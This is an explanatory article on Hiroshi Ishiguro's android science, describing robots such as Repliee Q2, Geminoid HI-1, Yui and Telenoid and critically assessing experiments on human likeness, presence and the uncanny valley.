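# Ishiguro's android science: building humanlike robots to understand what makes us human

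## The research programme and the robots it built

In android science, researchers build robots that look and move like people, then study how people react to them to find out what makes someone seem human. An android here is a robot designed to look and move as much like a human as possible. A mechanical-looking humanoid robot may also have a head, arms and eyes, but it is obviously a machine.

The programme is the work of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist and professor at Osaka University. He also led a group at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, according to IEEE's 2007 speaker biography *Hiroshi Ishiguro*. Scientific American's *Android Science* (2006) reports that he had hoped to become an oil painter, but mild colour blindness ended that plan and he went into computer and robot vision instead.

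### The founding argument

Ishiguro set out the programme in a six-page paper at a workshop in Stresa, Italy, on 25 and 26 July 2005, part of that year's cognitive science conference. The Ishiguro Lab's publication list gives the paper's title as *Android Science: Toward a new cross-interdisciplinary framework*. The organisers had already made the case briefly in their call for papers, a copy of which is in a mailing-list post by Ben Goertzel (2005), *Android science conference*.

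They argue that an engineer who wants a robot to behave like a person must first find out how people behave, and engineering has no methods for that. They also argue that a psychologist with a theory of how people behave needs a test that doesn't depend on a sympathetic reader to fill in the gaps. For example, anyone who programs a robot to follow the theory that listeners show attention by nodding must also decide how deep the nod goes, how soon it follows the speaker's words and what the eyes do meanwhile. If the result looks wrong, the theory has left something out. In this constructive approach, researchers try to understand a thing by building a version of it and seeing where the version fails.

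The organisers defined an android as an artificial system that looks and behaves like a human and can sustain natural relationships with people. They had in mind the Total Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation; in the total version, it also has to match a human in body and behaviour. None of the machines described below comes close to that without a person controlling it. Ishiguro's later papers define an android only as a robot with very humanlike looks and behaviour, and his machines are androids in this weaker sense.

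A longer article, subtitled *Conscious and subconscious recognition*, followed in the journal *Connection Science* in 2006. The subtitle refers to an oddity at the centre of the programme. Someone may know that a figure is an android and still react to it as a person. *Building artificial humans to understand humans* (Ishiguro and Nishio, 2007) explains that when somebody looks at an object, various modules in the brain compare sensory input with models of a human being, and the person's reactions depend on those comparisons. An experimenter can therefore measure a robot's human likeness by asking people for ratings or by recording responses they don't consciously control, and the two measures may disagree.

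### Looks or behaviour?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people talk longer to a robot that nods. She takes a metal robot with lenses for eyes, makes it nod for half of her visitors and sit still for the other half, and finds no difference. Nodding may not matter, or it may matter a great deal between people but have no effect when the head is metal. With a mechanical-looking robot, she can't tell whether people are reacting to how it looks, to what it does, or to both.

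Ishiguro and his colleagues call this the appearance-versus-behaviour problem, and they thought their own field had neglected it. Robotics researchers compared behaviours and left the robot's appearance to industrial designers. Ishiguro and Nishio had some reason to think this was a mistake, because brain-imaging studies had found that certain brain areas become active when people watch a human perform an action but not when the agent isn't human. If so, the results of an experiment on a metal robot's gestures might reflect how people respond to its appearance rather than to the gestures.

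An android should help because its appearance is fixed and close to a person's. If people still treat it differently from a person, its looks are less likely to be the reason, and its movement or timing more likely. The experimenter can then change one thing at a time, such as by running the same body with and without blinking.

This narrows the problem but doesn't fully solve it, because appearance and behaviour aren't independent. Ishiguro and Nishio wrote that the more human a robot's features are, the more sophisticated its behaviour has to be before it looks natural. A nod that looks acceptable on a metal head may seem wrong on a silicone one. They also wrote that the field still needed an objective, quantitative way to measure what appearance contributes.

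Work in android science is supposed to follow a loop that begins with knowledge about people. For one android, the team recorded human movements with a precise three-dimensional motion tracker and used the recordings to decide where to put the actuators, the parts that produce motion. People then meet the finished robot in an experiment, and the experimenter records their responses, such as where they look. If they look at the android's face differently from the way they look at a person's, the engineers learn that the face needs work, and the psychologists learn that people's gaze is sensitive to some feature the android lacks. The engineers then change the feature they suspect, and the experiment runs again. Repeating the experiment is important because the difference could have many causes, and a repair that removes it is much better evidence about which of them was at work.

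Two claims about android research are easily confused. The modest one is that androids are useful laboratory equipment. An android can go ten minutes without blinking or give forty strangers exactly the same smile, which no human actor can do, so psychologists can use it to study social responses under controlled conditions. The larger claim is that building androids can reveal what a human is. Ishiguro and Asada (2006) state this ambition in *Humanoid and Android Science*: "what we wish to know is what a human is".

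They did not expect android science alone to reach this goal. They called it "rather limited" because it deals with humanlike appearance and movement, and proposed a wider "humanoid science" that would also reproduce internal mechanisms, such as the ways a body senses and adapts. A year later, Ishiguro and Nishio gave appearance a bigger role, writing that one can define a human either by organic mechanism or by appearance.

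### Repliee Q2

Ishiguro's first android was a copy of his five-year-old daughter, and he later modelled another on the newsreader Ayako Fujii, according to Robohub's *Robots, androids, human presence and the uncanny valley* (2008). He moved on from the child android because its body was too small to hold enough actuators. Repliee Q2, which Osaka University developed with the company Kokoro, looks like an adult woman.

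To make a body like this, the team took moulds of a real person's body parts with a material that dentists use, cast the parts in plaster and joined them into a full figure. Human skin is soft and loses its shape under a mould, so the plaster figure lacked fine detail. The team made a clay copy, and professional sculptors restored the skin texture by hand. The team then used the clay copy to make another plaster mould, the mould to make a silicone master, and the master to make the final skin, which is 5 mm thick and covers a layer of polyurethane and the machinery. Ishiguro and Nishio report that nobody can distinguish the details from a human being's in photographs.

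People in the same room as the android can tell it is a robot, mainly from its eyes. A living eye is wet, silicone reproduces its outer corners poorly, and people look at the eyes first. The skin also loses its flexibility after a year or two, and it doesn't stretch enough for large movements of the joints. Small flaws like these may make people like a robot less than large ones do. This is the idea behind the uncanny valley, Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, much less when it is just short of fully humanlike, and then more again.

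Under the skin of the upper body are 42 pneumatic actuators, which compressed air drives, 13 of them in the head. Most robots use electric motors. The team preferred air for two reasons:

- Electric servomotors need reduction gears, and the gears whine in a way that sounds like a robot. Air is almost silent.
- When somebody pushes the android's arm, the air in the actuator gives a little, much as a human arm does. An electric motor with gears needs elaborate control software to do the same. The give also makes the android safer to touch.

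The price was a large and powerful compressor, which meant that Q2 could not walk, and movements slower than a person's.

Getting 42 actuators to produce one humanlike gesture was hard. More than five of them sit around each shoulder, and the stretching of the skin there has no simple relation to the movement of the joint beneath. The team trained a neural network on the relation between skin and actuators, and used Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique for generating smooth random variation, to keep the motion from looking stiff. They also put tracking markers on a person and on the android so that the android could copy the person directly. A human body can move in far more ways than 42 actuators can express, so any copy is a drastic simplification. In 2007 Ishiguro and Nishio could only hope that studying which simplifications work would show how human movement is organised, perhaps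 as a layer of small unconscious motions beneath the large deliberate ones.

Q2 senses its surroundings mostly through equipment installed in the room. Omnidirectional cameras, microphone arrays and floor sensors track the people nearby. The android's body has only touch sensors, which are thin films under the skin that register pressure when they bend. On a more sensitive setting, they can also detect the static electricity of someone standing close.

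Q2 could react to visitors by itself, but it could not keep up a conversation. People expect a robot with a human face to talk like a human, which AI could not do in 2006. Ishiguro and Nishio called AI with humanlike conversation the final goal of their robotics. In the meantime, they had a person operate the android.

### Geminoid HI-1

A Geminoid (from the Latin for "twin") is an android copied from a particular living person and usually teleoperated, meaning that a person elsewhere controls it and sees, hears and speaks through it. The first, Geminoid HI-1, appeared in July 2006 and is a copy of Ishiguro. By the time he spoke at a conference in Sydney, he had been cast in plaster from head to toe and expected to finish the robot within a few months. He told the conference that he would not need to come again. We Make Money Not Art's *Android Science* relays his words as "I will send my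 android instead".

HI-1 always stays in its chair. It has 50 pneumatic actuators, with 13 in the face, 15 in the torso and 22 in the arms and legs. The system consists of the robot, the operator's desk and a computer between them that the team calls the geminoid server. Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita (2007), in *Geminoid*, describe the system in enough detail to follow one sentence all the way through it.

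The operator sits in front of two monitors, which show the robot and its surroundings, and hears the visitor through headphones. When he says "Good afternoon," a microphone picks up the words and the desk sends them over the internet to the server. Meanwhile, an infrared motion-capture system tracks the corners of his lips, and software turns their positions into commands for the robot's mouth. Replaying his lip movements exactly would look bad, because the robot's face has far fewer actuators than a person has muscles for speech, and its air-driven actuators respond slowly. The software therefore applies rules of thumb that the team drew up by watching how Ishiguro's lips move.

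The server delays the sound for a set time because the visitor would otherwise hear the voice before the robot's mouth started to open. This delay accounts for network lag and the time the actuators need to start moving, so the lips move in time with the voice.

An operator could not control 50 actuators by hand while holding a conversation, so the server automatically adds micro-movements, the small motions people make unintentionally, such as blinking, breathing and shifting. It uses one set while the robot is "speaking" and another while it is "listening". The operator triggers larger gestures, such as a nod or a look to one side, by clicking on them with a mouse, and the server blends them with the other movements.

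Teleoperation began as a way round the limits of AI, but it also let experimenters vary body and operator separately. The same robot can speak for Ishiguro or for a stranger. Experimenters can also limit the link between robot and operator, for instance by cutting off one kind of information, and see what the visitor misses. Nishio and colleagues describe this as adding and deleting elements of a person to discover which ones are critical, and they say it was impossible before Geminoids. They wanted to study human presence, or *sonzaikan* in Japanese, the feeling that a person is there with you. Because Ishiguro is alive and available, experimenters can also put him beside his copy. The Ishiguro Lab's *Geminoid* page lists two later models, HI-2, also modelled on Ishiguro, and Geminoid F, modelled on a woman. According to the page, the lab studies the effects on the operator as well as the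 visitor.

Much of an android's value in experiments comes from behaving the same way every time. Teleoperation reduces that value, because an operator who chats freely varies from one conversation to the next. If a visitor warms to HI-1 during a conversation, the visitor is responding partly to the operator in another room. Experimenters can give the operator a script, but they then lose much of the natural conversation that teleoperation was supposed to provide.

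### Yui

Twenty years on, the android avatar Yui shows how far the engineering has developed. An avatar is a robot body that stands in for a distant person. Yoshihiro Nakata's group at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo built Yui. Ishiguro had only a small direct part. He produced the pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka where Yui stood, and the group thanks him for his support. In *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"*, Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier teleoperated androids worked well for visitors but badly for operators, who sat at a desk and saw the robot from the outside. Yui's operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through a camera in the robot's eye. The headset tracks the movements of the operator's face, gaze, head and hands, and Yui copies them.

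Yui is 120 cm tall, weighs 43.6 kg and has 55 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. It runs on electric motors and a battery instead of a compressor. The group chose cycloidal drives for the arms because these reduction gears are quieter than ordinary gearing. Fifteen motors move 22 points on the face, and the shoulder blades also move. The robot rolls on a wheeled base with a working knee that raises and lowers the body as if it were walking.

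Delay is still a problem. In laboratory measurements, the operator's jaw movement reached Yui after 0.38 seconds and his voice after 1.12, so Yui's mouth moved about three quarters of a second before the words were heard. HI-1's server was meant to prevent this same mismatch. Shinkawa and colleagues attribute the voice delay to software that changes the operator's voice to suit Yui's appearance.

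At the Expo, two Yui units ran for about 1,131 hours over 113 days between April and October 2025. Motors and mechanical parts failed, and some failures closed the exhibit for days. Near the end, the battery was so worn that the group switched to an external supply. This is a respectable record for such a complex machine. It is weaker evidence of how people respond to an android avatar, because Yui played back prerecorded speech and gestures for most of those hours and the group collected no questionnaires. The group also collected none when schoolchildren in Tokyo used Yui to talk to a class in Kanazawa, some 280 km away. The children could move only the head, through a webcam, and some found it confusing that the rest of the body did not follow.

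The numbers come from a public event in Kanazawa, where visitors talked in pairs for about two minutes, with one member of each pair speaking through the robot Yui. The analysis covers 52 operators and 49 interlocutors, who stood facing the robot. That makes 101 people, though the paper gives the total as 108. The table shows the share who answered on the positive side of neutral.

| Question | Operators | Interlocutors |
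|---|---|---|
| Better than a video call | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Felt the other person was in the same space | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| Would like to use such an avatar | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Controls were easy to understand | 92.3% | not asked |
| Could control the avatar as intended | 73.1% | not asked |
| Responses and behaviour felt humanlike | not asked | 91.8% |

The interlocutors were clearly happier with the experience than the operators. Only 6.1% of interlocutors rated it as worse than a video call, compared with 30.8% of operators, even though the design was meant to improve the operator's side. All these figures need some discounting because nobody made a video call during the study, so participants were comparing from memory, and they had chosen to come to an event that advertised a robot.

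A second group of 16 visitors talked to Yui while a trained researcher operated it, and 13 of them (81.3%) preferred it to a video call, compared with 34 of 49 in the first group. Shinkawa and colleagues take this as a sign that a skilled operator gives a better experience. Geminoids were supposed to make it possible to compare different people operating the same body, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size between these two groups.

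## Experiments on when people respond to an android as a person

Ishiguro's group tested whether people who glimpsed an android would take it for a person. According to Scientific American, an experimenter drew back a curtain for two seconds while the participant tried to name the colour of a cloth behind it. Participants didn't know that the android Repliee was sitting there too. Of those who saw it motionless, 70% realised that they had seen a robot, compared with only 30% of those who saw it make micro-movements.

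The cloth kept people from inspecting the figure for flaws. This matters because people who know they may be looking at a robot start to doubt real humans. In a later test, researchers seated the android Actroid-F beside a person in the same outfit and gave participants five seconds to pick out the human. When the researchers then seated two humans side by side, about half of the participants could not say which one was the robot.

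The drop from 70% to 30% is large, but it is hard to know how far to trust it because Scientific American does not give the number of participants. Failing to notice a robot is also different from seeing a person. Participants had two seconds and had to name a colour, so they may barely have looked at the figure.

Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues (2006), in *Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android*, avoided the second problem by asking people directly whether they had seen a human being. Each participant had one or two seconds to look at a still Repliee Q2, a moving one, or a real person sitting naturally. The team had based the android's movements on a study of how people move their eyes, eyelids, necks and chests when they sit. Participants identified the real person as human most often, then the moving android, then the still one. When they had two seconds to look,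 they took the moving android for human significantly more often than the still one. The team then compared the movements in pairs and found that eyelid movement contributed most to both human likeness and likeability.

Noma and colleagues called their procedure a Total Turing Test, but it tested less than that name suggests. People saw the android sitting in a chair for two seconds. They didn't speak to it, so the test didn't cover conversation, and they didn't have time to see its movements repeat or look closely at its eyes. A pass under these conditions is weak evidence that the android would seem human in a ten-minute meeting. Ishiguro told Scientific American that two or ten seconds of confusion were possible, "but a whole day is not".

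### Looking away to think

In a longer meeting, people know they are facing an android, so asking them whether it is human is pointless. Asking how humanlike it seems is better, but they may answer from what they know about it rather than how they reacted to it. Ishiguro's group therefore looked for responses that people don't deliberately control, such as where they look, how far away they stand and the pitch of their voice. In *Does Gaze Reveal the Human Likeness of an Android?*, Minato, Shimada and colleagues (2005) argue that very humanlike machines can draw out the responses people direct at each other better than mechanical-looking ones can. If so, those responses can be used to measure how humanlike a machine is.

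MacDorman, Minato and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Human Likeness by Eye Contact in an Android Testbed*, used eye contact to test whether people respond to an android as a person. People often look away while they think about a question. They may do it to shut out distraction, or the brain activity involved in thinking may shift their gaze. A third theory is that looking away is a social signal to the other person that "I'm thinking". Only if the third theory is right should it matter much who is asking the question. The team reasoned that if people look away from an android just as they look away from a person, they are treating it as a person, or at least as a social agent.

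Japanese students sat opposite a questioner and answered questions. They already knew some of the answers, such as their age, and had to work out others, such as a word of eight letters. The researchers filmed their faces and coded the direction of their gaze from the end of each question to the start of the answer. The questioners were a female student and the android Repliee Q1, which made small movements, occasionally yawned and spoke in a recorded voice through a speaker in its chest. The researchers told eight students that the android was acting by itself and showed seven others how an experimenter operated it.

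| Questioner | Students | Eye contact while thinking | Eye contact when answer known | Looking straight down while thinking | Looking straight down when answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 17 (thinking), 12 (known) | 27% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Android, presented as autonomous | 8 | 25% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Android, presented as operated | 7 | 16% | 54% | 27% | 15% |

Students looked away more while thinking, whether a human or the android was asking. With the human questioner, though, a difference of this size would turn up by chance about 14% of the time if there were no real effect, so the experiment didn't firmly establish the habit against which it compared responses to the android. With the android, the difference was much bigger and statistically significant in both groups. Most of the increase came from the easy questions, when students held eye contact with the android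 more than half the time. They may have felt free to stare at a machine, which would be close to the opposite of treating it as a person.

The directions of gaze are harder still to interpret. Earlier work had found that Canadians tend to look up and to the right while thinking, but these students tended to look down. They looked down less with the "autonomous" android, and the team suspected that they didn't regard it as a social partner. If that was right, the tendency should have weakened further among students who knew that an experimenter was triggering the questions, but it got stronger. The researchers then suggested that these students were signalling to the experimenter through the android. That could be true, but they proposed it after the prediction had failed and didn't test it separately.

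MacDorman and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small and the responses too variable for a detailed interpretation, but they conclude that breaking eye contact can be used to evaluate an android's human likeness. Scientific American went further, saying the gaze experiments suggest that people can unconsciously accept androids socially. The study tested fifteen students with an android and made no comparison with a mechanical-looking robot, which is too little evidence for that claim. It is more useful for showing how to collect such data.

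In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026) had 14 adults talk to an android and judge each of its facial expressions, including how strange it seemed at that point in the conversation. Eye-tracking glasses and video recorded each person's gaze and facial movements for 2.5 seconds after an expression. When an expression seemed strange, people looked less at the android's mouth, and several measures of movement around their own mouths increased. Because the study compares moments in a conversation with the same android, the android's general appearance can't explain the difference. The study is small, and it finds signs that an expression seemed strange rather than signs that people took the android for a person.

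### Copying a face that seems creepy

Some evidence suggests that unconscious measures can disagree with what people report, which would strengthen the case for using them. In the first experiment in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* (2014), participants watched videos of an android and a man making facial expressions. They rated the android as less positive and less humanlike than the man, and as more than moderately creepy. Some of them still spontaneously copied its expressions, and whether they did was unrelated to how uneasy it made them.

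People copied the android less than the man, and only with the zygomaticus, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. Those who copied the android also rated it as more humanlike, but the copying did not track people's discomfort. Questionnaires may therefore be a better guide to the unconscious response than the argument against them suggests, provided people are asked about human likeness rather than discomfort.

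*Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry* (2026) examines how quickly people copy an android's facial expressions. Participants lowered their brows and raised the corners of their lips after delays comparable to those in earlier studies of people copying people. They were faster to part their lips and drop their jaws. Similar timing would be expected if the same process were at work in both cases. However, similar delays measured in different laboratories are weaker evidence than a comparison of a human and an android in the same experiment.

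### Blinking in time with Geminoid F

The most carefully controlled of these experiments concerns blinking. People who watch a video of someone speaking tend to blink just after the speaker does, at pauses in the speech. In *Eyeblink Synchrony in Multimodal Human-Android Interaction*, Tatsukawa, Nakano and colleagues (2016) asked whether people would do the same with an android in the room. Geminoid F gave talks of nearly four minutes, taken from a Japanese radio programme, and moved only its mouth and eyelids. The participants had electrodes around one eye and knew that the researchers were recording their eye movements, but not that the study was about blinking. They averaged about 98% on the quizzes that followed each talk, which confirmed that they had been listening.

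Two people who each blink often will sometimes blink together by chance. To account for this, the team shuffled the gaps between each listener's blinks 1,000 times to estimate how many would fall just after the android's blinks by chance. They then divided the period around each android blink into quarter-second slots and looked for slots in which the listener blinked more often than expected from the shuffled data.

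In the first experiment, with 27 people in the analysis, people blinked clearly more often 0.5 to 0.75 seconds after the android blinked at a pause in its speech. They also blinked more often after it blinked in the middle of speech, but later, at 1.0 to 1.25 seconds. The earlier video study had not found this second effect. Tatsukawa and colleagues suggest that it was simple mimicry, perhaps because the android moved so little otherwise that its blinks stood out.

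The second experiment gives some evidence that listeners weren't responding to the pauses in the speech alone. The android looked away from the listener throughout the talk, and the rise in listeners' blinking disappeared even when the android blinked at the pauses. If the pauses alone had caused the rise, the direction of the android's gaze shouldn't have mattered. But this experiment used the same people at the end of the same session, and it split the 26 in the analysis into groups of 14 and 12. With smaller groups and more tired listeners, it might have missed a real effect.

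The third experiment, with 30 new people in the analysis, is harder to interpret. Each person listened to one talk with a hand resting on the android's hand and another without touching it. The experiment found synchrony only with touch, and the paper's abstract states that touch enhanced it. But the direct comparison between the two conditions just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and finding an effect in only one condition doesn't establish that the conditions differ.

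The condition without touch was also almost the same as the condition that had produced synchrony in the first experiment, but this time it did not produce synchrony. Tatsukawa and colleagues note that the listeners sat about 80 cm from the android instead of 120 cm, which may have felt too close, but they did not test that explanation. If the 40 cm difference did remove the response, the response may depend on personal space, or it may just be fragile.

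The team also had no human speaker and no mechanical-looking robot in the experiments, and they say it remains unclear which feature of the android mattered. The results therefore don't separate the effect of appearance from that of behaviour. A less humanlike machine may also produce responses of this general kind. Chaminade (2011), in *A Social Cognitive Neuroscience Stance on Human-Robot Interactions*, reports on "resonance", an overlap between how people represent their own actions or feelings and how they represent someone else's. People's behaviour showed significant resonance with a humanoid robot that moved like a living thing, though less than with a human. If a metal robot gets part of the response, researchers would need to compare the android with one to find out how much the silicone face adds.

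Researchers discussed the methods of android science well before the blinking experiments. In 2006 the journal Interaction Studies published an article by MacDorman and Ishiguro on the advantages of androids for cognitive and social science, along with four commentaries and a reply. Tom Ziemke and Jessica Lindblom contributed *Some methodological issues in android science*, and Thierry Chaminade and Jessica Hodgins wrote on artificial agents in the social cognitive sciences. In *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016) argued for using robots in such experiments because researchers can control one partner's behaviour, appearance and expressiveness. The blinking study made good use of this control over behaviour but did not vary appearance.

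### Is it him?

A Geminoid raises a further question, because its operator is a real person. Does the visitor feel that this person is in the room?

Ishiguro's colleagues at ATR compared Geminoid HI-1 with a videoconference. Participants felt the operator's presence more strongly when he talked through the android than when he appeared on a monitor. They also rated the android and the man on the monitor as equally humanlike. Since the man was in fact human, they were presumably rating how the encounter felt, and a flat image feels less like meeting someone. This also complicates the first result, because HI-1 not only has a face copied from Ishiguro but is also a solid, life-sized object on a chair. Either difference from the monitor could have produced the stronger sense of presence.

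People can also feel that somebody is there without feeling that it is a particular person. In *Representing Personal Presence with a Teleoperated Android*, Nishio, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) studied the feeling that a particular person is there, which they call personal presence, by testing two children who should be hard to fool. The children were Ishiguro's ten-year-old daughter and a co-author's four-year-old son, who had not known Ishiguro before. Each child had two sessions with Ishiguro and two with HI-1, which he operated from another room. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes and consisted of tasks such as watching videos, talking about photographs and playing word games.

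The researchers measured how much each child spoke compared with Ishiguro or the robot, how often the child returned the partner's gaze, and how much the child moved. In his first task with HI-1, the boy said about one word for every hundred the robot said, whereas he had talked more than Ishiguro in the same task with him. With the robot, he sat still at first and later kept looking at the exit. By the second session with HI-1, two weeks later, he was talking almost as much as he did with Ishiguro. The daughter's behavior differed less between her father and the robot. She worked out that her father was controlling the robot, found it scary mainly because of its features, and said its movements were strange. She preferred her real father, partly because the robot couldn't play Wii.

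The boy in the study saw Ishiguro first and insisted that Ishiguro was the robot, even though he was alive and breathing. After meeting HI-1, the boy decided that he had been mistaken and that HI-1 must be the robot. Later he thought HI-1 was a person who refused to take off a strange mask.

The experiment's design probably contributed to his confusion. The researchers had asked Ishiguro to limit his movements to match HI-1's. This was a sensible way to make the two conditions comparable, but it made him less humanlike. Matching a person to an android can remove some of the differences the experiment is meant to detect.

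The team did no statistical analysis because there were only two children. The children may also have relaxed in the later sessions because they had got used to the room and the tasks, not only the robot. *Can a Teleoperated Android Represent Personal Presence?* (Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita, 2007) appears to describe the same study, so the two papers shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. Nishio and colleagues conclude that HI-1 did not fully convey Ishiguro's presence and that, overall, it was worse than other systems at conveying individuality. The videoconference result contradicts this only if feeling that someone is there is the same as feeling that a particular person is there. An android could easily be better than a screen at making children feel that someone is there, but worse at making them feel that it is their father.

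Ishiguro also described operating HI-1 remotely. When a visitor poked the robot, especially around the face, he had a strong feeling of being poked himself, although he could only see it happen on the monitors and the system sent him no sense of touch. He also began to restrict his own movements to those the robot could make. When he first saw HI-1 sitting still, it was like looking in a mirror, but once it moved it looked like somebody else, even though people who knew him well thought the movements were his.

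This is one man's testimony, and he is an unusual witness because he designed the programme, the robot looks like him, and he had operated it for a long time. His report is a good reason to run an experiment on operators, but it can't replace one. The experiment should use a measure that doesn't rely on the operators' descriptions, and ideally the operators would look nothing like the robot.

### Telenoid and the need for a close likeness

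To see whether presence depends on likeness, Ishiguro and his colleagues removed most of the likeness. Their teleoperated robot Telenoid is 70 cm long and weighs about 3 kg. It has a simple face, a torso and short arms, but no hair, eyebrows, hands or legs. The designers kept what they thought people need for communication and took out anything that suggested a particular age or sex. Telenoid has nine degrees of freedom, compared with HI-1's 50. Its skin is soft so that people can hug it while somebody talks through it.

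Ishiguro's group thinks people need at least two kinds of humanlike information, such as a voice and a touch, to feel human presence. On this view, a detailed copy of a person can even make that presence harder to feel. HI-1 looks like one particular man, whereas a person holding Telenoid can imagine whoever is speaking, and the group thinks people tend to imagine someone nice.

At a shopping mall, 75 people talked with an experimenter through Telenoid for five minutes. More than 70% preferred it to a telephone for talking to someone far away. About 36% found it strange at first, and about 73% felt more positive after hugging it. In a care home, nine of ten women with dementia responded well from the start. These are encouraging reactions to a novelty, but the mall visitors weren't comparing it with an actual phone call. Some of the women seemed to take Telenoid for a child, so they may have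 felt someone's presence, but hardly that of the adult operating it.

In a more controlled experiment, participants explained an electronic device to a partner who listened and nodded, either in person or through a moving Telenoid, a motionless one, a loudspeaker, an on-screen avatar or video chat. They then rated on a nine-point scale how much it felt like being with the partner. Movement strengthened this feeling, more so with a physical body than with an image on a screen. The moving Telenoid scored well below the real person and about the same as video chat.

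This makes it harder to attribute HI-1's earlier result to its face. Telenoid, a small hairless robot that nobody could mistake for its operator, did about as well as live video of him. A body that moves in the same room seems to account for much of the effect. HI-1 did better than video, which might mean that close likeness adds something, but the tasks and participants were different. Testing this would require the same operator to hold the same conversation through both robots, a comparison the Telenoid researchers list as future work.

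## The uncanny valley as an obstacle and as a measuring tool

Telenoid's designers stopped well short of a close human likeness, as Masahiro Mori, an engineering professor in Tokyo, had advised robot designers to do in 1970. Karl MacDorman, who worked with Ishiguro at Osaka University, helped translate Mori's essay into English. In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, MacDorman (2025) traces the idea to artificial hands that looked disturbingly real and to Mori's lifelong dislike of wax figures.

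### Mori's curve

Mori's graph plots a warm feeling he called *shinwakan* against human likeness. An industrial robot sits near zero on both. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs comes close to the first peak. Beyond that peak the curve plunges below zero, and at the bottom Mori placed a prosthetic hand with veins, fingernails and fingerprints. It looks real at a glance, but in a handshake it feels cold and lacks soft tissue. The curve then climbs to a second, higher peak, where Mori put a healthy person. He drew the curve from his own observations and took no measurements.

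Mori thought that movement exaggerates the whole curve. A prosthetic hand that moves by itself is much stranger than one that lies still, and an entire robot like that would be stranger still. He asked readers to imagine a room full of mannequins in which one starts to move. Even small errors in movement can make a robot seem strange. One robot face at the 1970 Expo in Osaka had 29 artificial muscles, but its laugh looked unnatural at half speed. Movement can also help. A *bunraku* puppet is not very realistic close up, but its movements make it seem human from a seat in the audience, and Mori thought people felt very warmly towards it.

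Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, because aiming for the second carries a far greater risk of falling into the valley. He pointed out that glasses look nothing like eyes but can still make a face more attractive. Ishiguro aimed for the second peak anyway. Yet Mori's essay ends with an idea close to Ishiguro's, that researchers should map the whole valley, partly "to know what is human".

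Anyone who wants to test the curve has to decide what *shinwakan* means. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, consulted Japanese linguists and learned that the word does not appear in dictionaries. MacDorman first translated it as "familiarity" and later used "affinity", while Bartneck and colleagues chose "likeability". If Mori meant familiarity, the valley should fill in as people get used to androids, but if he meant liking, it may not, since people can know something well and still dislike it. Liking is also not simply the opposite of eeriness. Among Bartneck's participants, liking correlated with familiarity (0.59) but only weakly with eeriness (−0.16).

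The horizontal axis is also a problem, because Mori seems to have mixed how human a thing looks with how human the character it represents is. He placed a theatre mask of an old man almost at full human likeness and a mask of an emaciated ghost much lower, although MacDorman points out that the old man's mask is no more realistic. An experiment that varies only appearance therefore tests a narrower claim than Mori's.

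### Eeriness as evidence

In their 2006 article in Interaction Studies, MacDorman and Ishiguro argued that the valley gives researchers a reason to build androids. MacDorman, in *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus*, had already set out the reasoning in a workshop paper the year before. It goes roughly like this:

1. People have a largely unconscious model of how another person looks and behaves.
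2. A very humanlike android gets them to apply that model. A mechanical-looking robot mostly doesn't.
3. When the android fails to behave as the model leads them to expect, they find it eerie.
4. An eerie reaction is therefore a sign that they had an expectation, even if they could never have described it.

Suppose an experimenter has the same android hold two conversations, shifting its gaze in one and staring straight ahead in the other. If people find it eerie only when it stares, she has learned that they expect a conversation partner to look away now and then. She could not learn this from a metal robot, because its stare would not seem eerie.

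The third step assumes that eeriness comes specifically from broken expectations about people. MacDorman raised this question himself but could offer only anecdotal evidence. Mori's moving mannequin doesn't fit this assumption easily, because it breaks an expectation about objects. An eerie reaction to an android might likewise mean "a person wouldn't do that" or "a doll shouldn't do that", and the experimenter can't tell which from the feeling alone. A lack of eeriness also doesn't show that the android met people's expectations, because they may have had none or may have stopped treating the android as a person.

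Experiments with blended pictures bear on whether eeriness depends on specific faults. Pollick's *In Search of the Uncanny Valley* describes a study in which MacDorman and Ishiguro showed people a series of pictures that changed gradually from a mechanical robot to an android to a human. Eeriness ratings peaked between the mechanical robot and the android. The robot designer David Hanson used the same starting pictures and found the same peak. When he retouched the blends to make them more attractive, the peak disappeared, although people still saw a clear change from nonhuman to human.

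Bartneck and colleagues also objected that in some of these pictures the shoulders of the robot Qrio fade out, which no real robot's shoulders do. So at least part of the eeriness came from faults in particular images. This counts against a curve in which human likeness alone determines the feeling. But it helps MacDorman and Ishiguro, because they couldn't use eeriness to find a figure's faults if every near-human figure felt eerie regardless of them.

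### The switched-off android

MacDorman also proposed that an android that doesn't move like a living person may cause the feeling because it looks dead and so reminds people that they will die. He tested this with methods from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their culture's view of the world. After an unconscious reminder of death, they should like people who support that view more and people who threaten it less. Earlier studies had also found that such reminders made charismatic politicians more appealing.

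MacDorman recruited 63 volunteers through an online gaming site. He showed 31 of them a picture of an android's head and upper torso, and the other 32 a picture of a young Asian woman. To disguise the study's purpose and add a delay, he then showed everyone pictures of an ethernet cable, a coffee creamer and headphones, and asked them memory questions. Next they read speeches by two political candidates, one charismatic and one who stressed good relationships, and comments by two foreign students, one who praised the participant's country and one who criticised it. The table gives the average ratings on a nine-point scale.

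| Person rated | Liking, after android | Liking, after woman | Insight, after android | Insight, after woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charismatic candidate | 5.77 | 4.84 | 5.65 | 4.84 |
| Relationship-oriented candidate | 6.10 | 6.41 | 5.74 | 6.41 |
| Student who praised the country | 6.55 | 6.25 | 6.23 | 6.03 |
| Student who criticised it | 4.03 | 4.88 | 5.32 | 5.63 |

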